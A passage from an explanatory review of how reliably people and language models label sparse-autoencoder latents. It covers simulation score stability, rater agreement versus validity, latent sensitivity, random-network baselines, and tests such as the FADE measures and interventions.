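|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

In the second row, where only the draw changed, a latent's simulation score in one draw did not predict its score in the next. On Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the kind of SAE for less than 7%. The average over many latents was much steadier, so a study could report a mean that looks reliable even though the individual scores behind it change unpredictably from draw to draw.

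Detection was the most stable of the four scores van der Ben and colleagues tested, but its reliability on Pythia was only 0.18. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching 0.75 would require averaging over 14 draws on Pythia and about 40 on Apertus. Fuzzing matched human ratings best in Paulo and colleagues' study, but it was so inconsistent in these tests that van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone.

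These results seem to conflict with the correlation of 0.60 between simulation and human ratings, because scores that were pure noise wouldn't correlate with human ratings. This may be partly because Paulo and colleagues used many more examples per latent than most studies do. They also asked people and the simulator about the same labels, whereas van der Ben and colleagues tested whether a latent keeps its score when the evidence changes. A simulation score can be a reasonable judgement of one label on one set of texts but a poor measure of the latent.

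Human and model labels for a latent should be scored on the same text, so that an unlucky sample lowers both scores. Choi and colleagues did this, which makes their result more trustworthy than a comparison of one person's labels for 35 latents with a model's labels for 350. A different sample could still change which label scores higher on a particular latent. A researcher who wants to use simulation to settle a dispute between two raters should repeat it on several samples and report how often each label scored higher.

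### Does a simulator prefer labels phrased like its own?

If a language model predicts activations better from labels written in its own style, machine-written labels will score higher in simulation even when a person's labels are just as accurate. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), a study of image models, warns that using the same model to write labels and simulate activations may exaggerate a label's quality. It uses a different model for each task and argues that a simulator should predict activations much as a human would.

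Choi and colleagues trained their main simulator on labels from an explainer similar to the one under test, and they acknowledge that it could have learned links between wording and activations that make no sense to people. So they repeated the comparison with an ordinary Llama model. The machine labels' lead over the expert's shrank from 0.06 to 0.04, but all the scores were lower with Llama, and the lead was about the same share of the expert's score (11% with the main simulator, 12% with Llama). The main simulator's familiarity with the explainer's phrasing therefore doesn't seem to explain the result. Language models in general may still predict activations better from certain kinds of labels, which a test with a second language model can't rule out.

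The paraphrasing results of van der Ben and colleagues are more reassuring. Simulation scores barely changed when a label was reworded but kept its meaning. The form of intraclass correlation they used would also have dropped if one version had consistently scored higher than the others. But these results are about rewording in general, and even a varied set of paraphrases may not include the clipped notes or private shorthand that a human rater might write.

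Showing that two models give similar scores doesn't help much either. *C²R* repeated its evaluation with GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was above 0.81 for every method, but models from one family could easily share a preference for the same phrasing.

Style and content are also hard to separate in real labels. For a neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, Choi and colleagues' model wrote a label with three examples and scored 0.83. The expert's label named the same subject but listed seven examples, including "efficiency" and "outcome measures", and scored 0.74. The length of the list may have lowered the score. Or the simulator may have predicted activity on "efficiency" where the neuron was inactive, in which case the lower score correctly reflected a problem with the label's content.

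The direct test is to have both people and a model predict activations from each set of labels. Suppose machine-written labels average 0.60 and human labels 0.50 with a model simulator, but 0.45 and 0.43 with human predictors who see the same labels and texts. The machine-written labels' lead would shrink from 0.10 to 0.02, so most of it would depend on using a model as the predictor. If the lead were 0.10 with both, the machine-written labels would be better. Human predictors might score lower overall, as they did in the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues. No published study appears to have tested all four combinations of label source and predictor on latents.

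## Does agreement show that a label is correct?

Two raters can write the same label for a latent and both be wrong. Agreement between raters measures reliability, but it takes different evidence to establish validity, which is whether the latent responds to what the label describes.

Poor agreement limits validity because when two labels contradict each other, at most one is correct. Suppose two raters each label 100 latents and contradict each other on 40. At best, both are right about the other 60 and one of them is right about each of the 40, so 160 of their 200 labels are correct, or 80%. At worst, all 200 are wrong. Full agreement would raise the best case to 100%, but all the labels could still be wrong. For ratings on a scale, if raters' errors are random, the correlation between one rater's scores and the truth can't exceed the square root of the reliability. With a reliability of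 0.36, for example, the correlation can be at most 0.60.

The worst case sounds far-fetched, but careful people can easily make the same mistake if they work from the same evidence.

### Same texts, same mistake

Suppose a latent has a second meaning that accounts for 10% of its firings but only 1% of its strongest examples. Two raters see the same 20 top examples. The chance that none of the 20 shows the second meaning is

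$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$$

so 82% of the time both raters miss it. If each rater instead gets a separate random sample of 20 firings, the chance that both miss it is

$$(0.90^{20})^2 \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5%. Two things changed between these cases, and the table separates them.

| What the raters see | Both miss the second meaning | Only one misses it |
|---|---|---|
| The same 20 top examples | 82% | 0% |
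| Separate sets of 20 top examples | 67% | 30% |
| The same 20 random firings | 12% | 0% |
| Separate sets of 20 random firings | 1.5% | 21% |

Most of the improvement comes from sampling the whole activation range. Separate samples help in a different way, by letting raters disagree. In this model, raters who see the same texts either all find the second meaning or all miss it, so their agreement doesn't show whether they found it. With separate random samples, they disagree about a fifth of the time, which is a reason to examine the latent again.

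The calculation assumes that examples are drawn independently and that a rater who sees even one example of the second meaning will include it in the label. Both assumptions are optimistic. Top examples often come from similar documents, so 20 of them may provide less information than 20 independent draws. Raters may also dismiss a single odd example as noise. If each rater needs to see two such examples before mentioning the second meaning, both miss it 98% of the time when they see the same top examples and 15% of the time when they see separate random samples.

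Giving raters separate samples also doesn't correct for habits they share. Two raters who overlook grammar, as Marks and colleagues' raters tended to, could both label a latent "politics" when it actually responds to plural nouns in political text, however many examples they read.

In a more extreme case, from the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, a whole collection of texts hides a neuron's other meanings. Two annotators read each set of ten top sentences for a neuron, and they usually agreed that the sentences had a pattern.

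But the pattern often changed with the collection. Two people who read neuron 221's top sentences from Quora could both write "questions about what songs mean" and see nothing to contradict it, while two people who read its top Wikipedia sentences could agree just as firmly on dates. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to common text collections, which cover only a narrow part of the range of possible English sentences. If each annotator had read a different collection, they would probably have disagreed in many of these cases, which would have been more informative.

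Annotators agreed on a pattern in the top sentences for the random directions about as often as they did for neurons, so this agreement was not evidence that BERT used a direction as a unit.

### When a latent stays silent on matching text

Raters mostly read texts that activate a latent, so they rarely learn where it fails to activate. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* tests for such failures. For each latent, GPT-4.1-mini received 15 activating texts without a label and wrote ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

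Most latents did well on this test. But of 1,347 latents with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, all from an SAE with about a million latents, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. The true averages may well be lower, because the sensitivity study excluded latents that were rare or that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. At the largest size, this excluded 79% of latents.

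The language model may have written bad texts. The blinded human test was a check on this, and people rated 79% of the silent texts and 83% of real activating texts "indistinguishable" from a latent's known examples. The check is reasonable but small, with 62 silent texts and 24 real ones, so the 4-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points. The annotators did distinguish between texts, since they rated all 16 written for other latents as unrelated or only weakly related. Two of the three researchers worked on the annotation, and the team doesn't report how often annotators agreed.

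When a latent does not fire on text that people accept as matching its label, the label may be too broad because the latent responds to a narrower pattern than anyone noticed. Or the label may name the right concept but the latent fires on only some instances of it, for example because a more specific latent fires on the others instead. The test can also be at fault. Eight of the well-scored latents fired on none of their new texts, and for three of these the researchers suspect that the key words came too early in the text, before the latent had enough context.

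More raters won't reveal any of this, because they would accept the silent texts too. The gap matters most to someone who uses the latent as a detector. Suppose 10% of requests to a model are harmful, and two raters agree that a latent means "harmful requests". It never fires on harmless requests, but it fires on only half of the harmful ones, a sensitivity of 0.5. When it doesn't fire, the probability that the request is harmful falls only from 10% to 5.3%. With a sensitivity of 0.95, it would fall to 0.6%, even though the label and the raters' agreement would be the same.

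Texts written from an agreed label can show that the label is too broad, while texts written from the latent's examples can show that the latent activates on only some texts of that kind. In early trials, adding a machine-written label to the prompt used to generate new texts made those texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some labels were too general.

### Sensible labels from networks that learned nothing

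Even a label that is true of a latent may be poor evidence about what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random parameters. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each SAE, then scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more for small models.

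One control suggests why a random network does so well. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared, the scores dropped almost to chance. In an ordinary random network, a given word always has the same input vector. The random layers scramble that vector, but consistently enough for an SAE to detect the word.

This produces many latents that respond to a single word. In an untrained Pythia model, one latent is active on "trainers", whether the text is about tennis coaching, Asics shoes or simulation equipment. Two raters would probably both quickly label it "the word 'trainers'", and they would be right even though the network had learned nothing. Llama's label was worse, and included "units or marks of measurement". People might therefore label latents in random networks even better than the automated scores suggest, but no published study appears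 to have measured how often they agree on those latents.

Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here *p_t* is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *t*. A latent that fires on one token has an *H* of 0, and one that fires equally on eight has an *H* of 3. In random networks, *H* was generally low, and latents with a higher *H* tended to have poor labels. The trained network also had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had good labels.

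The shuffled model that Bricken and colleagues used as a control in 2023 gave a similar result. Its SAE had many latents for single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". The others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material such as code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations for them that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activations more structure than the mix of words in the data would alone. A hurried rater could still label a latent that fires on arbitrary parts of code "code", and a second rater might well agree, even though the latent doesn't fire on most code.

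Defenders of SAEs mostly accepted the result of Heap and colleagues but disputed its importance. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant, apparently Leo Gao, blames the evaluation methods and bets that latents from random networks are qualitatively much worse than those from real ones. Another points out that single-token latents are the easiest to explain, and relays the view of other SAE researchers that the labelling procedure accounts for part of the result. These replies contradict the paper less than they seem to, because Heap and colleagues say they are claiming only that average label scores can't show that SAEs capture more than a random network contains, not that SAEs capture nothing more.

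An agreed label is therefore stronger evidence for some latents than for others. Suppose raters agree on a label for 80% of latents from a trained network and 70% from a random one. Then an agreed label multiplies the odds that a latent came from the trained network by only 80/70, or 1.14. Now suppose they agree on a label that covers many different words, such as "something on hold", for 30% of the trained network's latents and 3% of the random one's. An agreed label of that kind multiplies the odds by 10. These rates are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones in a blind study that mixes latents from both networks.

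An SAE can also score well on automated interpretability when its latents stay close to their random starting directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. This SAE's automated interpretability score averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE.

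This restriction still left a lot of room to learn. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach about 0.6 with almost any direction that training favours. A stricter version gave each latent a fixed, random pattern to detect, and only about 30% of those latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a judgement on SAEs. Their results do mean that a readable label is weak evidence that an SAE has found the particular directions the model uses.

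### Testing a label that raters agree on

A label that both raters agree on still needs tests that could prove it wrong. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) offers four useful ones. A language model does the writing and rating, but people could do either.

| Measure | Test | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Write new texts from the label and compare the activations with those on ordinary texts | The label is too vague or wrong |
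| Responsiveness | Rate existing texts and check whether those that fit the label have higher activations | The latent doesn't track the labelled concept |
| Purity | Check whether the strongest activations in the same texts are reserved for the labelled concept | The latent has other meanings |
| Faithfulness | Change the latent's activation and see whether the model writes more about the concept | The latent doesn't promote what the label describes |

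Clarity and Responsiveness share a formula:

$$G = |2P - 1|$$

*P* is the chance that a text with the concept activates the latent more strongly than a text without it. If *P* is 0.55, *G* is 0.10, and if *P* is 0.98, *G* is 0.96. Ties should count as half, because otherwise a latent that never activates would score 1. Purity is the average precision. Suppose five texts are ranked from strongest activation to weakest, and the first, second and fourth fit the concept. The precision at those three texts is 1, 1 and 0.75, so Purity is their mean, 0.92.

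A label can score high on some measures and low on others. One unit responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was labeled "belt". Responsiveness and Purity were high because the texts that activated the unit did contain a belt of some kind, but Clarity was low because new texts about belts mostly lacked the expression. Two raters could easily have agreed on "belt" from the activating texts, and only testing the label on new texts would have revealed their mistake.

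Purity is the measure most likely to reveal a second meaning that both raters missed, if the texts come from the whole activation range. Puri and colleagues found that many neurons in a Llama model had low Purity even though their labels had high simulation scores. For the tenth of neurons with the highest simulation scores, Clarity and Responsiveness were only slightly better than average, and Purity was worse than average.

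These tests still need near misses, meaning texts close to the label's subject that don't clearly fit it. FADE compares texts written from the label with ordinary texts, so a label that is too narrow can get a high Clarity score. For an agreed label of "names of medicines", a tester should add texts about illnesses, instructions that mention no drug, and vitamins, and check which activate the latent. The ratings are also not fully reliable, since GPT-4o-mini, which produced most of them, gave the top rating to only 79% of the texts that GPT-4o had rated as clearly expressing a concept.

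Of these tests, only interventions directly measure what a latent does inside the model. Bricken and colleagues point out that an SAE is trained on activations alone, without information about how later parts of the model use them, so if a latent's effects make sense, that has to come from the model. For example, their DNA latent also fires on punctuation just before a DNA sequence. When the researchers switched it off, the model became worse at predicting the DNA that followed, so a rater would be wrong to dismiss the early firing as noise.

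A faithfulness score is the largest increase in concept-related output that any change to the latent produced, as a share of the largest possible increase. If 10% of outputs are affectionate with the latent at zero and 55% are with it turned up, the score is (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.50. The label "cats" might score close to zero for the latent that responds to cats and promotes "cute", so a tester should use the raters' label for what the latent promotes, not the one for what it responds to.

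Successful interventions also need a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether swapping latent values between cities could make a model place Paris in Japan while its people still spoke French. An ordinary SAE scored about 0.73. One whose latents wrote to completely random directions still scored between 0.57 and 0.62, and the loosely restricted version reached 0.78. The test trains a selector that can choose many latents to swap at once, so a good score doesn't confirm any single label. To check one label, a tester could turn up its latent and, separately, several random directions by the same amount, then have people who don't know which is which judge whether the outputs fit the label.
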